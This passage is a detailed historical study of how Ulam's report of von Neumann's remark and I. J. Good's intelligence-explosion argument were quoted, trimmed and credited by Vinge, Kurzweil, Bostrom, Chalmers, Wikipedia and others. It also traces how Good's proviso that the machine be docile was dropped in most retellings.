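If a writer joins Good's argument to the much later forecast the way Vinge did, that is also strong evidence that the writer used his essay, even if the writer has corrected every slip. It can't show which edition the writer used, because Vinge joins the two the same way in every version.

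A mention of Good's Meta-Golden Rule also suggests that a writer drew on Vinge, because nobody has yet found the rule in anything Good published. The writer must have used a version of Vinge's essay other than the magazine text, or an intermediary. If a lost article by Good containing the rule turned up, the mention would be much weaker evidence.

The essay's abstract, which begins "Within thirty years", is missing from the magazine text, the 2013 printing and the present copy on Kurzweil's site, so a writer who quotes it must have had another source. This check is useful because the title a writer gives is, by itself, a poor guide to the edition used. History of Information's *Vernor Vinge Predicts "The Singularity"* calls the essay "What is the Singularity?", as Kurzweil's site does, but it also quotes the abstract, so the present copy on that site can't have been its only source. "What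 is the Singularity?" is also the essay's first section heading, which someone could easily mistake for its title.

### "Tribute to John von Neumann"

The title Vinge gave Ulam's memoir is the most useful test for the von Neumann half of the pair, because his quotation from Ulam has no errors except the hyphen in later versions. Every version with a source list gives the title as "Tribute to John von Neumann". The memoir itself has only von Neumann's name and dates, on its first page and at the top of later pages.

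The title does not come from the 1958 memorial issue of the *Bulletin* in which Ulam's memoir appeared. Such issues sometimes have a title of their own, but this one, edited by John Oxtoby, Billy Pettis and G. B. Price, is also called "John von Neumann 1903-1957". Nor does the word come from Ulam's correspondence about the draft. In his letter to Oppenheimer, Ulam (1957) calls it simply "an article on Johnny von Neumann".

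No use of the "Tribute" title from before 1993 has been found, though an older book, bibliography or library catalogue could still contain one. For now, the best inference is that the title began with Vinge and that later writers who use it took the reference from him, directly or indirectly. If an earlier use were found, later writers might have taken the title from there instead.

The wrong title alone is still weaker evidence than "any any man", but it is useful because writers tend to copy references without checking them, and anyone who looked at the memoir's first page would see the mistake. A writer who cites a "Tribute" probably did not take the reference from the journal, though they may have read the memoir at some other time. The correct title doesn't show where a writer found the sentence, since a careful writer could find it in Vinge's essay and then look up the original.

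The rest of the reference can help a little in identifying the edition. The proceedings and both web texts place the memoir in number 3, "part 2", while the magazine text and the 2013 anthology omit "part 2". A reference with both "Tribute" and "part 2" therefore points to the proceedings or the web. If "part 2" is missing, that is only weak evidence for the magazine or the anthology, because anyone might shorten a reference.

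## Futurist writers who reused the quotations

By the late 1990s, a small group of futurists had taken up Vinge's singularity, and several quoted from the 1993 essay. They had probably seen both quotations, but few repeated either. Their earliest known use of Ulam's sentence is from 2001, when Kurzweil included von Neumann in a short history of the idea.

### Writers who quoted only Vinge

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published his web essay "Staring Into The Singularity" in November 1996. In his announcement, *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996), he described the essay as an attempt to "forcibly drive home the utter incomprehensibility of beings smarter than human". He proposed getting to the singularity as fast as possible as an interim meaning of life. He named no forerunners in this summary.

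Two years later, in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (Yudkowsky, 1998), he recalled taking Vinge's *True Names* out of the library and reading on page 47 that human history would reach "a kind of singularity", where extrapolation breaks down. He thought Vinge was right, and then that he knew how he would spend the rest of his life. He published his own essay a few months later. Vinge had used the same phrase in *Omni* in 1983, ten years before he quoted Ulam and Good. Yudkowsky therefore did not get the idea from those quotations.

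By 1998 Yudkowsky had very probably read the NASA essay too, because he cited Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030. He also described Good's runaway, a cycle in which "smarter intelligences" build superintelligences, but did not mention Good. He could have taken the idea from Good through Vinge, or worked it out for himself, as Vinge thought most people did. He later credited Good with the term "intelligence explosion" and told readers to forget von Neumann's word, "singularity", which he felt had acquired unsavoury connotations.

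The Australian writer Damien Broderick preferred to call the singularity "the Spike", because he thought the exponential curve of technology looked like one on a graph. His book *The Spike* came out in 1997, with a new edition in 2001. In *Excerpts from The Spike*, Broderick (2001) draws on Vinge's NASA essay, his 1986 afterword to the novel *Marooned in Realtime*, and a talk he gave to computer professionals in San Diego in February 1995. Broderick quotes neither Ulam nor Good there.

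Broderick quotes Vinge as saying that the change will throw away "all the previous rules". The magazine text has "all the human rules", so Broderick was using the proceedings or one of the web texts. He also quotes Vinge's prediction that the notion will become a commonplace and that the event may still be a great surprise. Vinge's next sentence is about the very few who saw it in the 1950s. Broderick stopped just before the von Neumann and Good quotations, so he had almost certainly seen them and chose not to use them there, though he may have used them elsewhere in the book.

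This is surprising, because Ulam's sentence would have given Broderick a famous mathematician's view of accelerating technology. He relied instead on Vinge, who was lecturing on the subject at the time. Much of the excerpt is about whether anyone can trust a curve that keeps getting steeper. Broderick reports the view of Daniel Clemmensen, another enthusiast, that progress will soon go from exponential to "hyper-exponential" without becoming a true mathematical singularity.

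### The 1998 discussion

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson collected comments on Vinge's singularity from thirteen people, including himself, Yudkowsky and Broderick. None of them mentions Ulam or von Neumann, and only two mention Good. The philosopher Max More writes that Vinge, "like I.J. Good", expects an immediate intelligence explosion, but he quotes only Vinge. Hanson opens his own comment with a quotation from Good.

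Hanson's short extract has three ellipses. It begins with the claim that an ultraintelligent machine could design better ones, continues to the "intelligence explosion", and ends with "more probable than not … within the 20th century". Vinge had joined these two distant passages of Good's paper in 1993, so Hanson almost certainly took his text from Vinge or from someone who had copied him. The extract doesn't include the place where "any any man" would appear, so that marker can't confirm the source.

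Hanson's cuts also change the forecast. Good wrote that someone would more likely than not build the machine within the twentieth century. Hanson's version seems to apply that date to the explosion instead, and makes the explosion both unquestionable and merely probable. Vinge is partly at fault, because someone who had seen Good's two passages forty-five pages apart would have been much less likely to join them this way.

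Hanson does not say he found the quotation in Vinge's essay. He calls the essay an "elaboration on I.J.Good's reasoning", which makes Vinge sound like Good's follower. Vinge himself said that people mostly came to the problem independently, and that he had discovered Good's paper. Hanson apparently took the order of the quotations to show who had influenced whom.

He did examine Good's argument more closely than most people who quote it. He says that some people imagine an engineer who works on making itself 1 percent smarter, and assume that this task never gets harder. Suppose the first improvement takes a week. The engineer is then 1 percent faster, so the second takes 1/1.01 weeks, the third 1/1.01² weeks, and so on. The total for infinitely many improvements is

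1 + 1/1.01 + 1/1.01² + … = 101 weeks,

so the engineer's intelligence would become infinite in just under two years. But if each improvement is also 1 percent harder than the last, every one takes a week, and the result is ordinary exponential growth with no special date. If the difficulty rises faster than that, growth slows down.

Hanson thought that improvements usually get harder to make, because people make the easiest ones first. Computers had made engineers much more productive for decades without speeding up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, because the design work had become harder too. This is a good objection to the fourth step in Good's argument, from better machines to an intelligence explosion, but it doesn't show that difficulty must rise as fast as productivity once machines do the designing.

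In the same discussion, the philosopher Nick Bostrom separated three claims that people called "the singularity", which he labelled Verticality, Superintelligence and Unpredictability. Vinge seemed to believe all three, but any of them could be true without the others. Bostrom mentions neither Ulam nor Good, but his distinction helps to explain why pairing their quotations is misleading, since the two support different claims. Ulam's sentence is about Verticality and possibly Unpredictability, and gives no evidence for Superintelligence. Good's argument is about Superintelligence and leads to Verticality.

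Vinge himself eventually brought up von Neumann. He agreed with Anders Sandberg, another contributor, that people could reasonably apply "singularity" to technical progress in several ways, and added that "the first such reference I know of was by von Neumann". He limited his own use to "one particular form of progress" and its consequences. This is a milder form of his 1993 caveat that von Neumann meant normal progress. In the same replies he said that his metaphor came from general relativity, which had no doubt taken the word from mathematics.

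### Kurzweil's shortened sentence

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, gives a short history of the word "singularity". He starts with its meanings in mathematics and physics, then lists von Neumann in the 1950s, Good in the 1960s, *Marooned in Realtime* in 1986 and the NASA paper in 1993. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, expands this history and says more about both von Neumann and Good in the first chapter, *The Six Epochs* (The Kurzweil Library, 2005).

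| Feature | Vinge's web text | Kurzweil, 2001 | Kurzweil, 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction | Ulam "paraphrased John von Neumann as saying" | Von Neumann "was quoted as saying" | Von Neumann "was quoted as saying" |
| "One conversation centered on" | Included | Left out | Left out |
| Progress of technology | "ever accelerating" | "ever accelerating" | "ever-accelerating" |
| "and changes in the mode of human life, which" | Included | Ellipsis | Ellipsis |
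| Ulam's name | In the text | Absent | Not in the text, which has a numbered note |
| Warning about "normal progress" | Included | Absent | Absent |
| Good | Argument, proviso and forecast | The term "intelligence explosion" | Argument without proviso or forecast |

Kurzweil accurately copied the words he kept, but he left out Ulam and the conversation Ulam was describing. Without that context, the passage reads as von Neumann's own words. Vinge had at least used the verb "paraphrased," so readers could tell that the wording might not be von Neumann's. Kurzweil instead wrote "was quoted," which implies that the wording was von Neumann's, and he didn't say who was quoting him.

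The ellipsis matters less. In Ulam's sentence, technology and the human way of life are both changing, and together they seem to approach the singularity. In Kurzweil's version, only technology seems to approach it. Kurzweil had little reason to hide the missing words, because they support him, and he probably cut them only for length. He defines the Singularity as a period in which technological change is so rapid, "its impact so deep", that it transforms human life irreversibly, which is close to a paraphrase of Ulam's whole sentence.

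### What Kurzweil takes the sentence to show

In 2001 Kurzweil mentioned von Neumann only in the history. In 2005 he also used von Neumann to open the discussion of his main theme, the difference between linear and exponential growth. He wrote that von Neumann makes "two important observations here: acceleration and singularity". According to Kurzweil, the first is that human progress is exponential, meaning that it grows by repeatedly multiplying by a constant rather than adding a constant. The second is that exponential growth starts almost unnoticeably and becomes explosive after "the knee of the curve".

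Neither observation is in Ulam's sentence. A quantity can accelerate forever without growing exponentially. For example, one that grows as the cube of time reaches 1,000 after ten years, 8,000 after twenty, 27,000 after thirty and 64,000 after forty. It gains more in each decade than in the one before, but it multiplies first by 8, then by about 3.4, and then by about 2.4. An exponential quantity would multiply by the same number each decade. "Ever accelerating" therefore doesn't imply exponential growth, though von Neumann may well have believed that progress was exponential, since he made a similar estimate for computing capacity.

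The knee is a problem because an exponential curve has no special point. Kurzweil's own parable shows why there seems to be one. The owner of a lake goes on holiday when lily pads cover less than 1 percent of the water. A few weeks later, the pads have doubled seven times, multiplying by 128. They cover the whole lake, and his fish are dead. The critical date in this story depends on the size of the lake. On a lake 128 times as large, the pads would have covered less than 1 percent on the day he came home.

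Von Neumann made much the same argument in *Fortune* in 1955, writing that technology had reached a crisis because the Earth was too small for it. That essay would have supported the parable better than Ulam's sentence. But it would have fit awkwardly with Kurzweil's larger theory, in which intelligence outgrows the Earth and spreads through the universe.

Kurzweil also explains the mathematical meaning of "singularity" with the function 1/x, whose value grows without limit as x approaches zero. That point is a pole, whereas the sentence he quoted refers to an essential singularity. He estimates that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will produce roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. He adds a second level of growth, in which the rate of exponential growth grows exponentially. He says that his curves, unlike 1/x, are finite at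 every point, and that the break exists only from the perspective of "unenhanced biological humanity".

Ulam wrote that progress "gives the appearance of approaching" a singularity, not that it would reach one. Kurzweil likewise writes that technology will appear to expand at infinite speed while its growth remains finite.

Kurzweil goes further in his history of the word, where he calls von Neumann's statement "the first reference to the Singularity" as an event that could rupture the fabric of human history. The image of a rupture is Kurzweil's own, and he had used it in 2001 to define the Singularity. Vinge had said in 1998 that von Neumann's was the first reference he knew of to a singularity in technical progress. Kurzweil turns it into a reference to the Singularity, capitalized and in his own sense of the word.

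### Why Kurzweil needed von Neumann more than Vinge did

For Vinge, superhuman intelligence came first, so a remark about accelerating technology was only a near miss.

Kurzweil puts acceleration first. His "law of accelerating returns" holds that evolution speeds up because each stage supplies the methods for the next, and that technology continues biological evolution by other means. He plots milestones from the origin of life to the World Wide Web to show a trend that began billions of years before computers. Superhuman intelligence comes in near the end, as the means of continuing the trend. When critics object that progress must eventually become too fast for people to follow, he answers that the shift to nonbiological intelligence will let progress continue.

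Von Neumann's apparent focus on normal progress disqualified him for Vinge but made him valuable to Kurzweil, who considers such progress fundamental. Good's argument is less useful to Kurzweil because it starts from a machine that already surpasses people and doesn't depend on any long-term trend. This probably explains why Kurzweil quoted a full clause of Ulam's sentence in 2001 but only two words of Good's paper.

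It also explains why Kurzweil could drop Vinge's caveat without feeling that he was suppressing anything. He knew that Vinge's idea was different. In both texts he reports that Vinge expected the Singularity to result primarily from "entities with greater than human intelligence", and in their online discussion in 2002, Vinge had distinguished von Neumann's sense of the word from his own. But Kurzweil does not tell readers that von Neumann and Vinge meant different things. Since Kurzweil's own Singularity includes both acceleration and superhuman machines, readers can easily suppose that von Neumann expected both.

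In the same year as Kurzweil's book, Vinge, by contrast, distinguished von Neumann's idea from his own in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005).

### Good without the proviso

In his 2005 book, Kurzweil quotes Good's definition and argument at the start of a section, directly after a long passage from Vinge. The quotation ends with the claim that the first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make". Good's sentence goes on to require that the machine be docile, but Kurzweil puts a full stop before this condition and does not mark the omission.

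This is the most serious change he makes to either quotation, because it makes a conditional statement unconditional. It also suits his expectations, since he writes that superhuman intelligences will appear to be "our devoted servants" and that future machines will be human even if they are not biological. Taking docility for granted makes Good seem to agree with him.

However, Kurzweil did acknowledge the danger elsewhere. The passage from Vinge just above ends with a runaway "beyond any hope of control", and a later chapter includes a section on protection from unfriendly AI. He may have wanted a strong last line, or he may have copied the quotation from someone who had already shortened it. Barrat noticed that people who quote Good's argument nearly always leave out the proviso.

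### Where Kurzweil found the quotations

Kurzweil very probably took von Neumann's sentence from Vinge's essay. His 2001 history follows Vinge's order, with von Neumann in "the 1950s" and Good in "the 1960s", and a few lines later he quotes from the opening of the same essay. That quotation has "greater than human" without hyphens, as in the web version of the essay, while Vinge's magazine article hyphenates the phrase. Kurzweil's website posted the web version in February 2001, a month after the date on his own essay. Readers could find there Ulam's name, the whole sentence and the warning that Kurzweil had left out.

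This evidence is less conclusive than a copied mistake would be. Kurzweil quotes too little of Good in 2001 to test for the doubled "any", and Vinge had copied Ulam's words correctly, so there was no error to copy. The hyphen in "ever-accelerating" doesn't help either, because it is missing in 2001 and present in 2005. A publisher's copy-editor probably added it.

The source of the Good quotation is less certain. It lacks two signs of Vinge's version, since it has "any man" without the doubled word and stops before the forecast that Vinge joined to the passage. Like Vinge's version, it omits Good's three references to his own papers without marking the gap, but many people leave out references when they quote. Kurzweil or someone working for him could have corrected Vinge's text, copied another writer's version, or gone to the original.

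The only sign of independent research is that Kurzweil heads the quotation "Irving John Good", where Vinge has "I. J. Good", so somebody had looked at another source. This is weak evidence that the source was Good's paper, because a library catalogue or biographical note would also give his full name. The new history mentions Vinge's *Omni* column, which the 2001 version does not, but Vinge had listed the column among his sources.

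In the book's acknowledgments, Kurzweil credits a research team, and Kathryn Myronuk in particular for her work on the notes. Moravec, More and Broderick were among the expert readers. More had mentioned Good in the 1998 discussion, so he could have suggested the quotation, but this is a guess. Their work on the book can't explain the von Neumann sentence, because Kurzweil had already published it in 2001.

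The long passage from Vinge is easier to trace. Kurzweil calls its source "The Technological Singularity", which is almost the title of the magazine version, but the passage includes the words "all the previous rules" and therefore comes from the proceedings or a web text. The book prints "still-shorter time scale" with a hyphen, while the present copy on Kurzweil's site has a dash there. Either an editor corrected the error, the team used another copy, or the dash got into the web page later.

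### The short version after Kurzweil

Kurzweil's ellipsis may help identify writers who took the quotation from him. Computerwoche's *QuickStudy*, a press explainer on the singularity, begins and cuts Ulam's sentence in the same places, then turns to Kurzweil. But it names Ulam, so its writer had either followed up Kurzweil's reference or used a second source. It also dates the conversation to 1958, the year after von Neumann died. Kurzweil is only a likely source, because the cut is in a natural place and two people could have made it independently.

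Williams, reviewing the book for *Philosophy Now* in *The Singularity Is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, omits Ulam and states as fact that von Neumann was the first to apply the word to technology's transformative impact. According to an archived Wikipedia article on the technological singularity, Kurzweil again cited von Neumann's use of the term in a foreword to von Neumann's *The Computer and the Brain*.

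## How scholars and reference works have used the quotations

Kurzweil emphasized von Neumann more than Good, while academic writers in the same years did the opposite. Bostrom quoted Ulam's sentence in full in 2005, the philosopher David Chalmers put it in a footnote in 2010, and a 2010 paper from the Singularity Institute left it out, but all three included Good.

### Good in front, von Neumann behind

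Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005) quotes Ulam on von Neumann and then Good, as Vinge does, with a paragraph on growth rates in between. That paragraph covers Moore's law, the trends Kurzweil had collected, and the world economy, which has doubled about every fifteen years in modern times. Bostrom then introduces the "singularity hypothesis", to which he thinks von Neumann "seemingly alludes". In the wide sense, it holds that such changes will lead to some kind of discontinuity. But nowadays, Bostrom writes, people often mean the more specific claim that self-improving AI will bring radical change within a very short time. He names Good as the first to state this clearly, in 1965.

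This arrangement is fairer to both texts than Vinge's. Ulam's sentence is about accelerating progress, and Bostrom puts it with other evidence of acceleration. Readers can also see that the word changed meaning between the two quotations. But Bostrom's date for Good is too late. Good had published the whole idea in a 1959 lecture, which he cites in the middle of the passage Bostrom quotes. Bostrom, like Vinge, leaves out the references there.

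Chalmers (2010) opens *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* with Good, whom he credits with setting out the basic argument. He says that Vinge introduced the term "singularity" in 1983 and that Vinge and Kurzweil spread it. Ulam's sentence appears only in a footnote to this claim, which says that, "As Vinge (1993) notes", Ulam describes a conversation with von Neumann "in which the term is used in a related way". Chalmers doesn't say which of the two men used it, and Ulam's memoir doesn't make this clear either. The footnote number comes at the end of the sentence in the journal, but in the copy on Chalmers's website it comes directly after "introduced", so the note works there as a small correction to the claim about Vinge.

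Chalmers then distinguishes three senses of "singularity." In the loose sense, ever faster technological change leads to unpredictable consequences. In the strict sense, speed and intelligence become infinite. His example is a machine that takes two years to design a successor that is twice as fast and 10 percent more intelligent. The successor designs the next machine in one year, that machine designs another in six months, and so on, so infinitely many generations fit into four years. In what he calls the core sense, which he uses from then on, a singularity is an intelligence explosion through Good's mechanism, whether or not speed and intelligence become infinite.

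Ulam's sentence fits only the loose sense of "singularity", which may be why Chalmers makes so little use of it. Using the word for Good's mechanism also affects who gets the credit, because it makes Good the author of the idea by definition and leaves Vinge credited with a word. In his later reply to 26 commentaries on the article, Chalmers gives "a singularity (or an intelligence explosion)" a single definition.

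Vinge also defined the singularity as the point where existing models of the future stop working. Chalmers mentions this only indirectly, through a classification Yudkowsky published in 2007 that assigns "accelerating change" to Kurzweil, the "event horizon" to Vinge and the "intelligence explosion" to Good. The classification doesn't fit Vinge's essay very well. He belongs with Good as much as in a separate school, because he called superhumanity the essence of the singularity and described the runaway at length.

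*Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) goes furthest in tracing the singularity to Good. It begins with his proposal that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter. It then says that "later authors" have called this the technological singularity, citing Kurzweil and Vinge for the name. Neither Ulam nor von Neumann appears in the text or the references. Yudkowsky and his colleagues worked for or with the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), so they were treating the word in their own organisation's name as just a label for an older idea.

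That oversimplifies the history. Vinge says he was using the word "singularity" in 1982, and he seems to have found Good's paper later, so he was not renaming Good's idea. The two ideas also differ somewhat, because three of Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence lead through networks, interfaces or biology rather than a machine like Good's.

### The missing condition

None of these papers includes Good's condition that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to control it. Bostrom and Chalmers both end the quotation with a full stop after "the last invention that man need ever make". Yudkowsky and colleagues paraphrase Good and end earlier, with the machines leaving human intelligence far behind.

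Their omission is the strangest, because much of their paper is about how to meet that condition. They want to build "Friendly AI", whose benevolent motives stay the same while it improves itself. Quoting the condition would have shown that Good, whom they credit with the idea, had seen the problem in the same sentence. The condition was also relevant to Chalmers, who concludes that people should build appropriate values into the machines.

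Kurzweil's 2005 book cuts the quotation at the same place, also with a full stop. Bostrom can't have taken the cut from the book, because his article came out some months earlier, in April 2005. Kurzweil could have taken it from Bostrom, or both could have used an earlier text. But they might easily have made the cut independently, since it falls at the most natural place to end.

### Where Bostrom and Chalmers found the pair

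Bostrom calls Vinge's essay "Technological Singularity", the title of the magazine article. But he quotes its prediction that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, which comes from an abstract the magazine didn't print. He must also have used the proceedings, a web text or somebody else's quotation. If he read the web text, he saw the Ulam and Good quotations together there, but he cites Ulam and Good directly and doesn't mention that Vinge had joined them.

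The 2011 reprint of Bostrom's article says that Ulam wrote about his "late colleague" in "a 1958 tribute". Neither phrase was in the 2005 article. "Tribute" could have come from Vinge, who wrongly put the word in the title of Ulam's memoir, but Bostrom or his editors more likely added both phrases as explanation. The reprint appeared in a collection for teaching academic writing, and students might need to know that von Neumann was dead and what sort of text Ulam had written.

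Chalmers's source is easier to identify because he, unlike Kurzweil, Hanson and Bostrom, says he is following Vinge. His bibliography suggests that he probably used the revised web text. It cites *Whole Earth Review* for Vinge's essay, but under the longer title of the symposium paper, and it gives "number 3, part 2" for Ulam's memoir, although the magazine's source list leaves out "part 2". The revised web text has the long title, a headnote that mentions the magazine, and the full reference to Ulam.

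But Chalmers gives the memoir its correct title, "John von Neumann 1903-1957", so somebody must have checked it against the journal or a catalogue. Without the words "As Vinge (1993) notes", his reference would suggest that he had found the sentence himself. A correct citation therefore proves little about where a writer first met a quotation.

Chalmers may also have relied on Vinge for Good's forecast. He writes that Good "predicts an ultraintelligent machine by 2000". Good only thought it more probable than not, and said so about forty-five pages after the argument that Chalmers quotes. Vinge's extract puts the argument and the forecast together, but Chalmers could have found the forecast himself by reading to the end of Good's paper.

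Yudkowsky and colleagues cite the proceedings, with the correct page numbers and a link to NASA's scan. Ulam's sentence about von Neumann is in that text, a few lines above Good's. If they consulted it, they left von Neumann out by choice, which would be consistent with Yudkowsky's low opinion of the word "singularity".

### Three versions of Wikipedia's article

Far more people have probably read the quotations on Wikipedia than in any of these papers. Wikipedia's editors have changed their account of von Neumann several times. An archived copy of the article is filed under September 2014, but its latest references are from 2012. Another copy is undated and cites a 2017 survey. The most recent copy is from March 2026.

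| Point | About 2012 | 2017 or later | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann's role | "Coined" the term | "First use of the concept" | "First person known to have discussed" a singularity in technological progress |
| Ulam's sentence | Words that von Neumann "spoke" | Ulam's report, once without "ever" and once in full | Ulam's report, once misquoted and once in full |
| Good's condition of docility | Left out | Included | Included |
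| People named as defining the idea by superintelligence | Vinge and Kurzweil | Von Neumann, Vinge and Kurzweil | Good, Vinge and Kurzweil |

The claims about von Neumann's priority became weaker and more accurate. Nobody can show that he coined the term, because the word may be Ulam's. "Discussed" is about as much as Ulam's memoir supports, and "known" allows for an earlier example that nobody has found. But the quotation became less accurate in the history section of the 2026 copy, which drops "the mode of" from "changes in the mode of human life" without marking the omission. The full sentence appears correctly further down.

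The worst error in any of the copies is in the undated one, where editors had added von Neumann to the people who define the singularity by the creation of superintelligence. They cited Vinge's essay for this, even though Vinge says there that von Neumann appeared to be thinking of normal progress. Perhaps someone read in the article's opening that von Neumann was the first to use the concept and assumed he had also defined it. By March 2026 Good had replaced him in the list, which is much closer to the truth.

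All three copies do contain, though in a different place, Vinge's warning that radical change from something like nanotechnology would not be a true singularity without superintelligence. By that test, von Neumann's singularity isn't a true one either, but none of the copies includes this point.

The copy from about 2012 also confusingly credits von Neumann with coining "singularity" and, a few paragraphs later, Vinge with coining "technological singularity". These credits may be compatible, since the terms differ, and a note gives evidence for Vinge. He did not use the full phrase in his *Omni* column, but he did in his introduction to "The Whirligig of Time" in a 1988 collection, *Threats and Other Promises*. He wrote there that people who raise their own intelligence and that of their creations will have fallen into a technological "black hole", a "technological singularity". He had made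 the same comparison with physics in 1983, and he quoted Ulam in the essay five years after the collection.

The same copy cites pages 115 to 126 of the NASA proceedings for the essay, but the essay is on pages 11 to 22. Anyone who repeats the wrong numbers probably took the reference from Wikipedia without checking the volume.

The placement of the two quotations has also changed. In the history section of about 2012, Ulam and Good have successive paragraphs, as they do in Vinge's essay. In the undated copy, Ulam is in the opening and Good's quotation comes later, under its own heading. By 2026 they were close together again, with a statement between them that "subsequent authors echoed this viewpoint". Because Good comes next, readers will naturally take him for one of those authors, although there is no evidence that he had read Ulam. The 2026 copy is closer than Vinge's essay to Good's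 paper in its treatment of his forecast, which it separates from his argument and puts in a list of predictions with the words "more probable than not" intact.

### A conversation dated after von Neumann's death

The press explainer in Computerwoche dates the talk between Ulam and von Neumann to 1958, the year after von Neumann died. The writer evidently mistook the year Ulam published his memoir for the year of the talk, an easy mistake for anyone who has only the quotation and its date.

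Other writers have given dates that are possible but have no better support. Wikipedia gave "mid fifties" in the copy from about 2012, and Orban told Vinge in 2008 that the two men had developed the concept in the 1940s. Vinge may have encouraged the later date, because he introduces the quotation with "In the 1950s". Ulam wrote that he had been von Neumann's friend for 25 years, so the conversation could have happened at any time from the early 1930s to the beginning of 1957.

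The Los Angeles Review of Books' review of *The Rapture of the Nerds*, by Charles Stross and Cory Doctorow, avoids the problem by saying that Ulam first used the term in 1958, in his account of a conversation with von Neumann. The year is that of the publication, and the word is credited to Ulam, who certainly wrote it. The reviewer adds that most later definitions "narrowed down" the progress in Ulam's account to machines surpassing people in intelligence. This is true of how the word has been used, but it makes Good's argument sound like a refinement of Ulam's remark, when Good started from the design of computers.

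### Broderick's complaint

In "Terrible Angels", a 2012 article on the singularity and science fiction, Broderick complained that writers were denying Vinge priority by citing Ulam and Good instead. The article appeared in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* symposium on Chalmers's paper (pages 20 to 41, according to the publisher, Imprint Academic). Broderick himself had long credited Vinge. In the excerpts from *The Spike*, he quoted Vinge's essay but stopped just before its quotations from Ulam and Good.

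The complaint is awkward because Vinge himself supplied both names. Chalmers says that he took Ulam's sentence from Vinge. A writer who repeats Vinge's own list of forerunners is hardly suppressing him, although people can keep repeating the list after forgetting who made it. That has happened at History of Information, which credits Good with originating "the concept later known as 'technological singularity'" in its entry on him and doesn't mention Vinge there. The site has a separate entry for Vinge's essay, but someone who read only the one on Good would not learn who joined the name to the concept.

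The preference for Good can also be defended on substance, because he stated the core argument first. He published it in 1959 and the widely quoted version in 1965, while Vinge's *Omni* column dates from 1983. Vinge himself wrote that Good had "captured the essence of the runaway". The preference also appears outside academic work. A columnist in the science fiction magazine F&SF divided the credit in 2009 much as Chalmers does, writing that Vinge coined the term for his specific usage but that it was Good "who came up with the theory in 1965". Barrat likewise counts Good's definition as the first of three, and adds that Good never used the word "singularity".

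If Vinge's recollections are right, he deserves credit for discovering the idea independently of Good, though he was not the first to discover it.

Who stated the idea first depends on what counts as stating it. The Wikipedia copy from about 2012 quotes R. Thornton, editor of a religious periodical, who in 1847 was worried about calculating machines in schools. He asked whether improved machines might one day find a way to fix their own faults and then produce ideas "beyond the ken of mortal mind". Chalmers cites John Campbell's 1932 story "The Last Evolution" as a science fiction antecedent. Good himself thought that people made the point almost nowhere except in science fiction.

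Good has a stronger claim to priority than Thornton, who raised the possibility more than a century earlier but only in passing, and whose machine repairs itself only once. Good gave an argument with a definition, a premise about machine design and a conclusion that others could test. By that standard von Neumann's claim is the weakest of all, since Ulam's sentence contains no argument or reference to machines. Broderick's complaint is right when a writer gives von Neumann priority over Vinge for the idea of superhuman intelligence.

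It is also right about some of the ways people credit Good. Several sources treat Vinge's idea as derived from Good's because Good's came first. According to the Wikipedia copy from about 2012, Vinge "greatly popularized Good's notion of an intelligence explosion", beginning with the *Omni* column. But he had probably not yet read Good's paper, and so was probably not popularizing it. Yudkowsky and colleagues make a similar mistake when they treat Vinge's singularity as a later name for Good's proposal, as did Hanson when he called the essay an elaboration on Good.

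Bostrom's version is milder but still ungenerous to Vinge, who he says discussed Good's idea "in a little more detail". Good's 1965 paper has a single paragraph on what the machines would do to society. Vinge's essay also covers bans, confinement and the amplification of human minds. Good had made some of these points elsewhere, but Bostrom cites only the 1965 paper.

Vinge also has a strong claim to the part of the definition he added, that prediction fails beyond the singularity. Good wrote one sentence about society changing in an "unimaginable way", and Vinge cut it from his extract. Vinge had already made the failure of prediction his main point in *Omni*, where he wrote that the world would "pass far beyond our understanding". Anyone who uses "singularity" for that failure is using Vinge's concept as well as his word, while someone who means only runaway growth in intelligence, as Chalmers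 does, draws more on Good.

### Credit since Vinge's death

Vinge died in March 2024. *Vernor Vinge, the greatest SF writer, 1944-2024* (2024), an obituary by a friend and former collaborator, ranks him above all others for exploring world-shaking ideas and credits his stories with having "introduced us to a concept". That claim is safe because many readers did first meet the singularity in his fiction, as Yudkowsky had in *True Names*, and introducing people to an idea doesn't require having thought of it first.

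The SF Encyclopedia also gives Vinge a central place. Its entry on the singularity calls his 1993 paper a "seminal essay" and notes that *Digital Rapture*, a 2012 anthology, reprinted it. Bostrom uses the same adjective in his book *Superintelligence*, where he writes that the popularization of the idea started with Vinge. This gives Vinge more credit than Bostrom's 2005 article did, but for popularizing the idea rather than originating it.

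Broderick died in 2025, according to the title of a *Locus* obituary listed in *‘Sci-Fi’ directory*. The ranking he had objected to was well established by then. In the March 2026 copy of Wikipedia's article, Good's 1965 model appears in the opening paragraph as the "most popular version" of the hypothesis. Von Neumann comes next, as the first person known to have discussed a singularity. Vinge follows both in the history section, where editors credit him with popularizing the concept and the term.
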